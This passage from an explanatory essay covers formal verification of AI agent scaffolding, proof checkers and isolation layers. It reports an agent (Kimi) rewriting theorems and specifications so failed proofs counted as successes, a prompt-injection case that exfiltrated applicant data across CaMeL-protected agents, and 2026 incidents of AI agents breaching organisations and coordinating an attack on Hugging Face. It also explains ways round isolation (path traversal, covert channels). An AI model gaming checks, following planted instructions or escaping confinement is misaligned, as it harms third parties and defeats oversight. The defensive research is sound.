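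It found no memory fault in the verified code, but found two faults elsewhere. One was in the parser that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. The parser could crash because it didn't check a size stated in the file before reserving memory. The other was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. A size calculation could overflow, much as in Bentley's binary search, causing the program to reserve too little memory. Every version of Lean up to that point had this fault. No theorem about lean-zip could have excluded it, because all of them assume that the runtime works.

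The proofs only partly explain the clean result. Lean's design prevents most memory errors in ordinary code even without theorems, and the unverified parser also had no memory fault of its own. The testing tools looked for crashes, memory errors and undefined behaviour. The theorems guarantee that the decompressed data is correct, which tools of this kind don't check.

In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked correctness proof. According to kirancodes, they found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. CompCert has also had a fault in its assumptions. Silva and colleagues mention that its mathematical description of the PowerPC processor set no limit on the size of a number stored inside an instruction. Real instructions have limited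 room, so the proof could cover instructions that the processor doesn't have.

### Faults in the compiler and the checker

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) describes a Lean function whose logical definition differed from its compiled code. The function extracts part of a text. For certain extreme positions, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The security company used both results in one proof to derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

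The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used the compiled-code shortcut that Vero's grader rejects. But a program written in good faith that calls such a function is also affected, because a correct theorem about the function's definition may be false of the code that runs. Lean's developers removed the mismatch within five days.

In July 2026 Lean's developers also repaired two faults in the kernel, either of which could make it accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The other fault was more serious. Ramana Kumar, also using AI, published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda,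 an independent checker written in Rust. According to the developers' post-mortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the two checkers had unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to inspect part of the proof, and the old nanoda wrongly accepted that same part. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the kernel's code.

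An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof, so a second checker is still worth having. But multiplying the two checkers' failure rates doesn't give the chance that both fail if a proof's author can search for a weakness in each and combine them. Ordinary mistakes are very unlikely to produce such a proof, but an agent that tries anything to get its proof accepted might produce one.

### Ways to check a specification

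*Mutation testing* makes small changes to a verified program, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a statement, and checks whether the altered program still meets the specification. If it does, the specification may be too weak. Amaral and colleagues did this for 794 real Dafny programs, examined by hand 284 of the changes that still verified, and found five weak specifications. One example is a program that should return the elements two arrays have in common. With one block deleted, it always returns an empty list but still verifies.

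Many changes that survive verification are harmless, because the altered program does the same as the original. Silva and colleagues therefore run both versions to find an input on which the results differ. One Dafny method computes how many rungs a ladder needs so that no step exceeds a given distance, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462. An altered version returns 0 and also verifies. An existing benchmark had labelled this specification strong. Of the 3,910 specifications in the study, 85% were weak, though some of these may be loose on purpose. People had labelled 218 of the specifications by hand, and 20 of those labels were wrong, 19 of them because the specification was weaker than labelled.

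Even if no altered version survives, the specification could still be weak in a way that small changes don't reveal. To prove that a specification is strong, Silva and colleagues call the method twice on the same input and have Dafny prove, from the specification alone, that the outputs are equal. This rules out the ladder problem but not a wrong requirement. The cipher specification with the reversed shift could pass, since it may well determine a single wrong output. The test is also of little use for safety properties, which deliberately allow many behaviours.

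A program that provably meets a specification shows that the specification is feasible. The agents in Vero could also prove a specification impossible. Neither kind of proof detects a specification that is too weak. For example, the routine that returns an empty list proves that "the output is in ascending order" is feasible. Checking that a specification isn't vacuous takes a further step. Silva and colleagues have Dafny try to derive a contradiction from the premises, but Dafny may fail to find one that exists. A single concrete input that meets the premises shows that they don't contradict each other.

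Two authors can also write specifications independently from the same description, and an agent can then try to prove them equivalent. In the CLEVER audit, this comparison exposed most of the wrong references, while attempts to prove code correct exposed only about half. It is also cheap, with a median cost of $1.17 per proof attempt by Claude. However, Sosso and colleagues found that it often fails for reasons other than an error in a specification. In one exercise, which is to find a root of a polynomial, all the specifications the agents wrote required an exact root, while the reference accepted an approximate one, although the description never mentions approximation. When Claude wrote specifications for up to four interpretations of each of 105 unmatched problems, only 15 of the 290 specifications matched the reference.

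A specification can also be wrong even when it agrees with the reference. Three of the specifications that agents wrote contained the same error as the reference. Two of the equivalences that Claude proved were vacuous, because CLEVER counts any two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either.

The usual way to reduce errors in the trusted base is to make it smaller. De Moura argues for a kernel of a few thousand lines, which people can read in full. He also thinks the company that supplies the AI shouldn't supply the verifier. A small kernel helps, but the July faults show that it can still contain errors, and it doesn't prevent faults in the compiler or the runtime.

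### When an AI writes the specification

Agents are already fairly good at writing specifications. With some guidance, Claude wrote valid ones for 157 of the 161 CLEVER problems, whereas half of the reference specifications written by people were wrong. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage because the exercises are famous and the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's verdicts. Claude's errors were mostly missing constraints, the kind of error that a proof attempt is least likely to reveal.

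An agent that writes the specification, the code and the proof can also make its task easier by proving a weaker claim. In early runs of the audit, Kimi often edited text it was supposed to leave unchanged, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove or by rewriting the specification, and some failed attempts were then counted as successes. The researchers made their software restore the original text, but that fix doesn't work when the agent is supposed to write the specification, because there is no original to restore.

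A second agent can review the specification, but it may misread the task in the same way. At some point a person has to say what the program should do, though that person may not need to read Lean. GPT-5.4 once reproduced an error from a CLEVER reference in its own specification, and the researchers found the error when they added the problem's test cases. The output of a mutation test can also reveal such errors. Someone who has never seen a formal specification can look at the ladder, hear that the specification allows both 462 extra rungs and none, and see at once that the specification is wrong.

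This works only for the cases somebody tries, and only if people agree on the answer. De Moura points out that a specification for a voting system or an AI safety monitor contains value judgements, so someone has to decide what counts as correct. Publishing the specification lets others inspect that decision, but they may still disagree with it.

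## Proving limits on what an agent's scaffolding lets through

The scaffolding around a model can have a much shorter specification than the model's replies. A proof about scaffolding can treat the model as a source of arbitrary actions and show that the code around it produces only permitted effects. The earlier proof that an agent's budget never drops below zero, for example, holds whether the model attempts a purchase because it misread the request, followed an instruction planted in a web page, or was trying to spend as much as possible.

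In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved limits on what an agent framework lets through. An agent framework is a package of ready-made scaffolding that developers build agents on. To their knowledge, nobody had deductively verified one before.

### From actions to effects

The framework defines a fixed set of *typed actions*, and the model can act only by producing one of them. Each action has a kind and arguments, such as "read the file at this path". In Dafny, the model is represented as a method with a return type and no body. A proof can use only the method's type, so it must hold for every action the method could return. Verification researchers call this treatment *havoc*.

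The framework responds to each action with a *boundary event*, which represents an effect on the outside world, such as opening a file. If the framework rejects the action, the event is "no effect". The policy is a condition on the action, the event, and the states before and after the step. Moon and Varshney call a property *boundary-enforceable* if such a policy can express it. Examples are "no money goes to an account outside this list" and "no file outside this folder is read".

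The proof compares two state machines. The abstract machine is a short description of what a safe framework may do. The concrete machine describes the framework's dispatch loop, which receives each action and decides what to run. Dafny checks four claims:

1. The abstract machine obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The two machines start in matching states.
3. Whenever they are in matching states and the concrete machine responds to an action, the abstract machine can respond to the same action with a matching event, and the resulting states match too.
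4. If a step of the abstract machine obeys the policy, so does the concrete step that matches it.

The concrete and abstract machines start in matching states and stay matched through any sequence of actions, whichever model chooses them. Every concrete step therefore has a corresponding abstract step. The abstract step obeys the policy, so the concrete step does too. This is the soundness theorem, and the step-by-step matching is called *refinement*.

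Suppose the agent may read only files under /home/ana/work, and the model outputs a request for /home/ana/taxes.pdf. The abstract machine can respond only with "no effect". If the dispatch loop had a branch that opened the file, the abstract machine would have no matching event, and Dafny would reject the proof.

Dafny then compiles the verified code to Python. For the theorem to apply to the running agent, every outside effect available to the agent must also pass through the typed actions and appear in the formal model as an event. Moon and Varshney call this assumption *effect exclusivity*. The trusted base also includes the policy, the definitions of "matching", Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the AI model's text into typed actions. It doesn't include the AI model, its prompts or its training.

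### The PocketFlow proof

The verified framework, PocketFlow, has about 100 lines of code. A developer describes an agent as a graph of nodes, and each action determines which node runs next. The verified interface has four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read files only under one folder, call only tools on a list, and take only a limited number of steps.

The final theorem is about the loop's own records. It establishes that every path in the list of reads starts with the folder's path, every tool in the list of calls is allowed, and the step counter stays within its limit. It applies to the agent's actual disk reads only if the agent cannot read a file without creating a record.

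The first rule's guarantee also depends on the wording of its condition in the theorem, StartsWith(path, workspace_root). If this only compares text, as its name suggests, then /home/ana/work/../taxes.pdf passes because it starts with /home/ana/work. But ".." means "go up one folder", so the path leads to a tax file outside the workspace. A shortcut inside the workspace that points outside it would pass too. Other code could resolve such paths before the check, but then the guarantee depends on that code.

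The second rule checks a tool's name, not what the agent does with it. If "send email" is on the list, the agent may send any text to anyone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which a developer can limit an agent, including which tools it sees, which arguments it may pass and how much data comes back. PocketFlow's policy limits which tools the agent may use, but limits arguments only for file reads. The same method would apply to a stricter policy that also restricted recipients or amounts.

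### Four runs and an empty property

Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 did the synthesis. To keep the specification from merely restating the code, they used what they call an information barrier. The model derived the safety property from a description of the interface and a template written in advance, without seeing the implementation.

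Each specification then had to pass three checks before the final verification. It had to parse and type-check within 30 seconds. A version of the proof with its main content removed had to fail. A version with a plausible modelling error also had to fail, much as in mutation testing.

The process was run four times, on two agents, each with and without the barrier, and everything passed. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Runs without the barrier used 25% to 56% more tokens because the model also had to read the code.

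But one of the properties that passed restricted nothing. The second agent looks up documents to answer questions, and its code keeps one list of documents it has read and another of documents it is allowed to read. The template had fields only for tool calls and allowed tools, not for documents. With the barrier, the model used the tool-call field to represent documents, so the rule "every tool call is on the allowed list" restricted which documents the agent could read. Without the barrier, the model distinguished documents from tool calls and left the tool-call field empty at every step. An empty list always satisfies the rule, so Dafny accepted the proof and all three checks passed, even though no rule applied to the documents.

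This specification is vacuous, like those in the previous section, but harder to notice because the rule looks sensible and works for other agents. The deliberately damaged proofs still failed as they should, because the damage was in a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list a rule refers to can contain something. Even the good version is awkward, because a reviewer has to know that "tool call" means "document".

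### Effects that bypass the gate

Effect exclusivity is a strong assumption for a Python program. Any function in the agent's process can open a file or a network connection with one line of code, without going through the dispatch loop. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend also running the whole process in a sandbox that limits what it can reach.

A tool can also do more than its description suggests. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. An allowlist would still permit calls to that tool, and the theorem about the list would still be true.

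Timing creates further gaps. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the controls that six widely used frameworks offer for pausing or stopping an agent. Five of the frameworks can ask a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Suppose an agent plans a payment and an email in the same step, and the payment needs approval. In all five frameworks, the pause held back only the payment, and the email could go out while the person was still deciding. The frameworks' documentation doesn't formally promise otherwise, but a user who clicks "reject" would reasonably expect nothing to have happened.

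Khan first showed this with small test programs that involved no AI model. When language models drove the unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked an effect, and a leak followed every time the model produced a plan of the dangerous shape. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so these tasks did not expose the gap.

Moon and Varshney's state machine doesn't model concurrency, so their theorem would not rule out this kind of leak in a framework that runs actions in parallel. Khan's repair is a separate program, SoundGate, that must approve every effect before it happens. Khan proved properties of a mathematical model of SoundGate's core, then compared the model with the Rust code on 12 million operations and found no differences. Because that comparison is a test, the proof doesn't fully cover the running program. SoundGate also depends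 on every effect passing through it, which is the same condition as effect exclusivity.

### What the alternatives prove

Other systems also check an agent's actions before they take effect, but differ in how much of the checking is backed by a proof.

| System | What it checks | What a proof covers | What rests on tests or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment verification | Each typed action against a policy | The dispatch loop, for every sequence of actions | The policy, and that no effect bypasses the loop |
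| CaMeL | The origin and permitted readers of the data in each tool call | Nothing machine-checked | The interpreter and the policies |
| VeriGuard | Each action against a generated policy function | That the function meets its contract | The contract, and the facts a language model extracts |
| AgentSpec | Events against "if this, then that" rules | Nothing, though the rules have an exact meaning | The rules and the code that evaluates them |
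| Cedar | Each request against permit and forbid rules | Properties of the language, and questions about particular policies | That the running engine behaves like its mathematical model |

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, defends against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that one language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only return values. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python uses these labels to allow or deny the call. An email can therefore change a value in the plan, but it can't add a step. According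 to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions.

CaMeL separates the plan from the data, which is a reason to expect it to be safe even from attacks nobody has tried. A filter trained on past attacks can't offer that. But a programming error in the interpreter or a policy could defeat CaMeL's protection. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds some formal checking. It turns the plan into a finite state machine before anything runs, and a model checker (a program that examines every path through such a machine) compares it with rules about the order of actions. One rule for a security team is that no agent may disconnect a computer before requesting approval. In a test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had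 chosen rules that CaMeL can't naturally express. CaMeLoT could also check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies in advance. Most of the rest depend on facts that exist only when the plan runs, such as who can open a shared file.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a proof about the policy itself. A language model turns a request such as "the agent cannot email anyone outside the company" into a Python function and a contract, which specifies what must hold before and after the function runs. A verifier called Nagini then proves that the function meets the contract. Because the language model also writes the contract, the researchers advise users to check it by hand.

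The proof also doesn't cover how the function gets its arguments. When the agent is about to act, another language model reads the context and fills them in, including details such as the list of recipients. If it misreads an address, the verified function can approve an email based on false information. PocketFlow also needs a parser for the model's output, but its policy checks the same action that the framework carries out. A parsing mistake may make the agent take a different action from the one the model specified, but it can't let a forbidden action bypass the check.

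VeriGuard's test results are good, but they are little evidence of the proof's value. VeriGuard reduced successful attacks to zero with all four models tested, but so did a baseline in which a language model judged each action, and so did VeriGuard before the researchers added the verification step. VeriGuard's advantage was that agents completed more of their tasks, for example 63.3% instead of 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

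*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) relies on rules and tests alone. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, and the language defines exactly how they interact. For example, if an agent is about to transfer money to someone who isn't a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. But nobody has proved that the code that checks for family members gives the right answer. With rules written by people, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87% of the risky programs in a test of coding agents, but some of its rules for the robot didn't match the request. When asked for a rule against pouring liquids with unsafe results, it banned all pouring, including watering plants.

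Cedar is a general permissions language from Amazon Web Services that developers can use for agents as well as people. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), each rule permits or forbids a principal (whoever is asking) to perform an action on a resource, with optional conditions. A rule might permit an agent to read documents unless they are confidential. The paper *Cedar* (2024) describes a translation of policies into logic that lets a tool determine their properties exactly, such as whether a rewritten policy grants the same permissions as the old one. This makes Cedar policies easier to check than rules in ordinary Python.

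Cedar's developers also modelled the language in Lean and proved properties of the model. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that they found and fixed four bugs while working on the model and proofs for the validator, the part that checks policies for mistakes. Customers run an engine written in Rust, which the developers test against the Lean model, as Khan did with SoundGate. Cedar also doesn't store earlier requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) lists this as a limitation for agents, because many useful rules depend on what has already happened. A Cedar rule can cap a single purchase, but it can cap total spending only if the application supplies the running total.

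### Narrow interfaces and useful agents

The theorem guarantees less as the interface gets broader. Suppose a developer adds a general shell command to PocketFlow's list of tools. A shell can read any file the process can reach, delete data or open network connections. Using it still counts as the event "called an allowed tool", so the policy holds and the proof remains valid, but it no longer rules out anything that matters. Moon and Varshney acknowledge this and conclude that safety work should shift towards designing narrow interfaces.

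Limits on what scaffolding lets through are easier to prove for some agents than for others. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), most agent benchmarks don't state requirements precisely enough to verify. Where they do, simple rules can enforce many of the requirements without making the agent less useful, although some still need a model's judgement. An agent that books appointments probably doesn't need a shell. A coding agent usually does, and replacing the shell with a narrow action such as "run this project's tests" hardly helps if the agent can edit the tests, because it can put any program in them. Any limit on what that program does has to come from the isolation beneath the scaffolding.

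*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the flexibility that makes agents valuable also tempts developers to give them broad tools and credentials from the start. An agent with both a broad tool and a narrow one may then use the broad one unnecessarily. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

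Strict rules also block legitimate work, even when they work as intended. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, and both systems blocked 17 of them. The plans came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a better planner might have found permitted ways to do some of those tasks. AgentSpec caused a smaller loss, with the household robot completing 54% of its safe tasks instead of 59%. These results come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

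Restrictions on an agent may reduce its usefulness less as models improve. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models under a stricter version of CaMeL and found that more capable models tended to lose less usefulness, and that the loss was modest for the strongest. This is encouraging for narrow interfaces, since an agent that plans well can do more with fewer tools.

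### Harm through permitted actions

No boundary rule can express "the agent doesn't deceive the user". A policy can check who receives an email and how long it is, but true and false emails produce the same kind of event. An agent can also give bad medical advice in its reply without using a tool. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness, deception and manipulation outside their method for this reason. A developer could add a second model that judges each message and make its approval a condition for sending. The proof would then guarantee that the second model approved every message sent, but not that those messages are honest.

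Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. An agent that may read a confidential report and search the web can leak the report by putting sentences from it in search queries. A policy can prevent this if it takes history into account, for example by forbidding web searches after the agent has read anything confidential. But whoever writes the policy has to anticipate the combination, and this rule would block a lot of legitimate research. CaMeL's labels are more precise because they track individual pieces of data instead of the whole session.

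Combinations of agents raise the same problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent retrieved the data and the second summarised it, and both correctly treated it as untrusted. The second agent then put the summary in its request to the third, which sends messages. An agent under CaMeL trusts its user's request, and the third agent's user was the second agent. The third agent followed the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

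The researchers had switched off CaMeL's data policies, one of which might have blocked the email. Their point about the plans is that the attacker added a step to what the system did without any single agent breaking its rules. Their remedy keeps instructions and untrusted data in separate channels when one agent calls another. Across their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels.

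### Whether better models weaken the guarantee

Moon and Varshney claim that their guarantee, unlike one that depends on a model's training, doesn't weaken as models become more capable. The theorem supports this. If its assumptions hold, no sequence of typed actions can produce a forbidden event, and a more capable model has the same actions to choose from.

The assumptions are facts about code, so a better model doesn't make them false, but it does make a hidden flaw more likely to matter. A weak model might run for years without requesting /home/ana/work/../taxes.pdf, whereas a stronger one trying to get the file might use that path on the first day. A long record without incidents is therefore poor evidence that the assumptions will hold for the next model. Moon and Varshney reply that engineers can trace and repair such flaws whatever the model's ability. This is true, but a repair doesn't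 recover stolen data or reverse every payment. Developers can also use capable models to look for the flaws first, as people did when they found the faults in Lean's kernel with AI help.

Capability also changes how much harm an agent can do within the rules. Suppose an agent is allowed only to read one folder and message one colleague. A weak model can do little with those permissions, but a strong one might persuade the colleague to open the tax file and paste its contents into the chat. The agent has emitted no forbidden event, and the theorem still holds because it doesn't cover what the colleague does.

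## Verified isolation beneath the agent

When a coding agent has a shell, the software layers below its scaffolding impose most of the limits on it. These layers confine a program the same way whether a person or a model wrote it.

An operating system's *kernel* controls memory, files and devices for every other program. It keeps programs on the same machine apart because they can't read each other's memory or open a network connection without going through the kernel. A *hypervisor* keeps whole *virtual machines* apart, each of which runs its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. Cloud companies use hypervisors to rent parts of one server to different customers. A *network filter* keeps machines apart by passing some of the traffic between them and dropping the rest.

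Developers often run agents in containers, which share one kernel with everything else on the machine, so a single fault in that kernel may let an agent escape. An agent in a virtual machine would usually need a fault in the hypervisor as well. But neither containers nor virtual machines protect another company's server if the network filter lets the agent's traffic through.

### What a proof of isolation covers

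Researchers usually prove three properties of a kernel or hypervisor. *Functional correctness* means that the code does what its specification requires, for every request in every state. *Integrity* means that one part of the system cannot change another part's private data without permission. *Non-interference* means that what one part can observe does not depend on another part's secrets.

Non-interference is the hardest of these to define. Let A and B be two virtual machines on one server, and let s and t be two states of the whole server that look the same to A and differ only in B's secrets. Write this as s ~ t. Let step(s, p) be the state after p, which is either A or B, takes its next step from s. Non-interference then requires:

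*If s ~ t, then step(s, p) ~ step(t, p), for p = A and for p = B.*

Two runs that look the same to A at the start therefore look the same to A after any number of steps, whatever B does with its secret data.

A kernel can be functionally correct, meaning that it follows its specification, and still fail to isolate two parts of a system, A and B. Many kernels number new programs in order. If A starts two programs and they get the numbers 17 and 19, A knows that B started one in between. B could send A a message this way, by starting a program for each 1 and waiting for each 0, without either part touching the other's memory.

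A loose specification can also permit a leak. For example, it might let the kernel hand out any free block of memory. The code could then give A an even-numbered block if B's secret is 0 and an odd-numbered one if it is 1. Each choice meets the specification, but A learns the secret. A proof that the code refines the specification therefore doesn't by itself show that the code preserves confidentiality.

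### seL4

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a *microkernel*, which does only the work that must happen inside a kernel and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. A program can use a block of memory or message another program only if it holds a *capability* to do so, a token that the kernel stores and no program can forge.

*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof that the C code meets its specification is about 200,000 lines long and was written for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. It took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Testing and earlier use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof effort found another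 144.

The team added a proof of integrity in 2011. In 2013 they proved non-interference, which required first removing free choices, like the one about memory blocks, from the specification. The same year they showed that the compiled program behaves like the C code, so the C compiler no longer had to be trusted.

These theorems leave out several ways in which isolation can fail:

- **Timing.** The model has no clock. If B can slow down A's memory noticeably a thousand times a second, it can send A a 128-bit key in about an eighth of a second without violating the theorem.
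- **Hardware.** The proof assumes that the processor enforces memory protection. In 2018 researchers published Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. The proof also assumes that devices such as network cards don't write to memory they shouldn't touch.
- **Configuration.** If an administrator gives two programs a capability for the same block of memory, seL4 correctly lets them share it. The non-interference theorem also requires the kernel to run each part of the system on a fixed schedule.
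- **Unverified code.** The original proof assumes that the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel are correct. It also covers a kernel on a single processor core, whereas a server in a data centre has dozens.

Most agents still run on unverified kernels because verifying a kernel takes so much effort. The first seL4 proof took about 2.3 person-years per thousand lines of C. At that rate, verifying the tens of millions of lines in Linux would take tens of thousands of person-years. This estimate is crude, and it is probably too low because Linux was not designed to be verified.

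### Amazon's hypervisor

Amazon Web Services (AWS) avoided this problem by verifying only a small part of its hypervisor, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which sits between the rest of the hypervisor and customers' virtual machines. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes it as the only component that mediates access to customers' data. The engine controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. Other hypervisor components have to go through a small set of calls, so a fault in the rest of the hypervisor shouldn't expose a customer's memory.

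AWS engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust that they could describe in Isabelle/HOL. They proved functional correctness, integrity and a form of non-interference. They also proved that each verified operation finishes, which Hoare's original rules could not establish. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. The total had grown to about 330,000 by the time Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented the work at a 2026 conference.

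The 2026 accounts make a narrower claim than Mulligan's announcement, which describes the engine as correct "for all operations". Saidi limits the claim to the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues add power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of memory faults and similar events. They had not yet verified the management of attached devices or the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices to a virtual machine. A fault in either part could affect isolation without contradicting any theorem.

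Saidi also lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the assumptions. AWS deals with some timing channels by design instead of by proof. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that customers never share the processor's L1 and L2 caches (the small, fast memories closest to each core) or threads on the same group of cores. This removes the channels that depend on those resources, but customers on one server may still share other resources, such as the connection to main memory.

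Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Academic researchers had verified hypervisors before, as Mulligan acknowledges, but AWS runs this one commercially, on all instances that use its Graviton5 processors. For now, outsiders have to take much of the claim on trust. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would be a considerable improvement because they could then see exactly what has been proved.

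An AI company could use such a machine to confine the programs an agent runs. The machine would not isolate the model itself, which normally runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and often serves many customers at once. Keystone, a project described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), aims to build software for serving language models with machine-checked guarantees. One concern is leaks between customers whose queries share a GPU. The British agency ARIA funds the project, which started only recently. In its call for proposals, ARIA argued that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", since a checker can reject a bad proof.

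### The breaches of 2026

In the summer of 2026, it became known that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside systems during tests (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). Whether a proof of isolation would have helped depends on which assumption failed.

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that three of its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. A verified kernel or hypervisor would not have prevented these breaches, because it enforces whatever configuration it receives. If that configuration allows traffic to the internet, letting the traffic out is correct behaviour.

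A proof about the network configuration could have shown that no machine in the evaluation could reach any address outside a given list. An engineer would specify this property, and a program would check it against the actual routes and filter rules. This is a much smaller task than verifying a kernel. However, the check is useful only if the list is right and the rules on the machines are the ones the program checked.

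In OpenAI's case, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another as well as from the outside. The company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concludes that a swarm of its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, that July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

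Non-interference between the agents would have ruled out such a board. But a real system has to allow some flows, and a theorem about it can rule out only the rest. If agents pass messages through a service they may all use, such as shared storage, the hypervisor treats each message as permitted traffic. If they get out through an unpatched fault, a proof helps only when the fault is in the verified component. A proof about the hypervisor would cover a fault in its memory handling but not one in a file server the agents can reach.

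Isolation can therefore fail in three ways that look alike from outside:

| What failed | Would a verified kernel or hypervisor have covered it? | What else a proof would need to cover |
|---|---|---|
| The configuration allowed too much | No | The network's routes and rules |
| Agents misused a permitted service | No | Which information may flow through the service |
| An unpatched fault let agents out | Only if the fault was in the verified part | The component with the fault |

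### What to verify next

A study published in June 2026 by RAND, an American research institute, examined whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure" the infrastructure that AI runs on, in the words of the summary on Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed data centres for running models in which the most critical components would be minimal, built for one purpose and developed with formal methods. The report says such centres can be built with existing technology. But they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These restrictions would make it hard to run a coding agent that needs to download a new library every few minutes.

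RAND is also funding an attempt to reduce the work that proofs require. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project to verify, with AI assistance, about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel. The lines handle the handshake in which two computers agree on keys for WireGuard, which encrypts the traffic between them. Verifying them at seL4's rate would take nearly three person-years. The code is already in use and was not written to be easy to verify, so it tests the method better than a new program would.

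A broader agenda appeared in July. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts to rank projects for improving AI security. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance, but it was not among the ten most cost-effective areas. Their list of candidates for proof includes:

- hypervisors and the network inside a data centre, including its routes
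- limits on how much data an agent can upload
- boundaries between agents that share a machine, with a limit on how fast information can pass between them
- logs that provably record every event and that nobody can alter
- configurations in which an operator states the desired result, such as "agent A can communicate with agent B but not agent C", and a proof shows that the system implements it.

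The last of these would address the kind of failure Anthropic had. Gekker and colleagues also point out that some network properties are easier to verify when an AI company runs agents internally, because it can inspect all of their traffic, while a cloud provider has to keep its customers' data confidential even from itself.

The upload limit is attractive because it needs no judgement about content. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and a verified gateway passes at most one gigabyte a day, stealing the weights through that gateway takes at least 1,000 days, unless the agent can compress them. But the limit does almost nothing to protect a password, which fits in a few bytes, or to prevent an attack on another company's server, which may need only a few kilobytes.

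As for cost, the agenda measures effort instead of money. Its cost-effectiveness score is

*average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1)).*

A risk management framework for agents ranked just below formal verification in importance and scored 0.84 on cost-effectiveness. Formal verification scored 0.03 or less, judging by its place in the full table. Every existing project also lowers the score, so the gap doesn't mean that proofs take 28 times as much work. The adjustment for existing projects assumes that projects in the same area can replace one another, which is doubtful for proofs, since Amazon's proof doesn't help a company that uses a different hypervisor.

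The ranking also rests on few people, with fourteen experts scoring importance and seven others scoring effort. One of the agenda's lead contributors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, and the agenda discloses that its recommendation of formal verification is closely aligned with that company's product. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. I would put more weight on the list of candidates than on the scores, since an engineer can judge each candidate on its merits.

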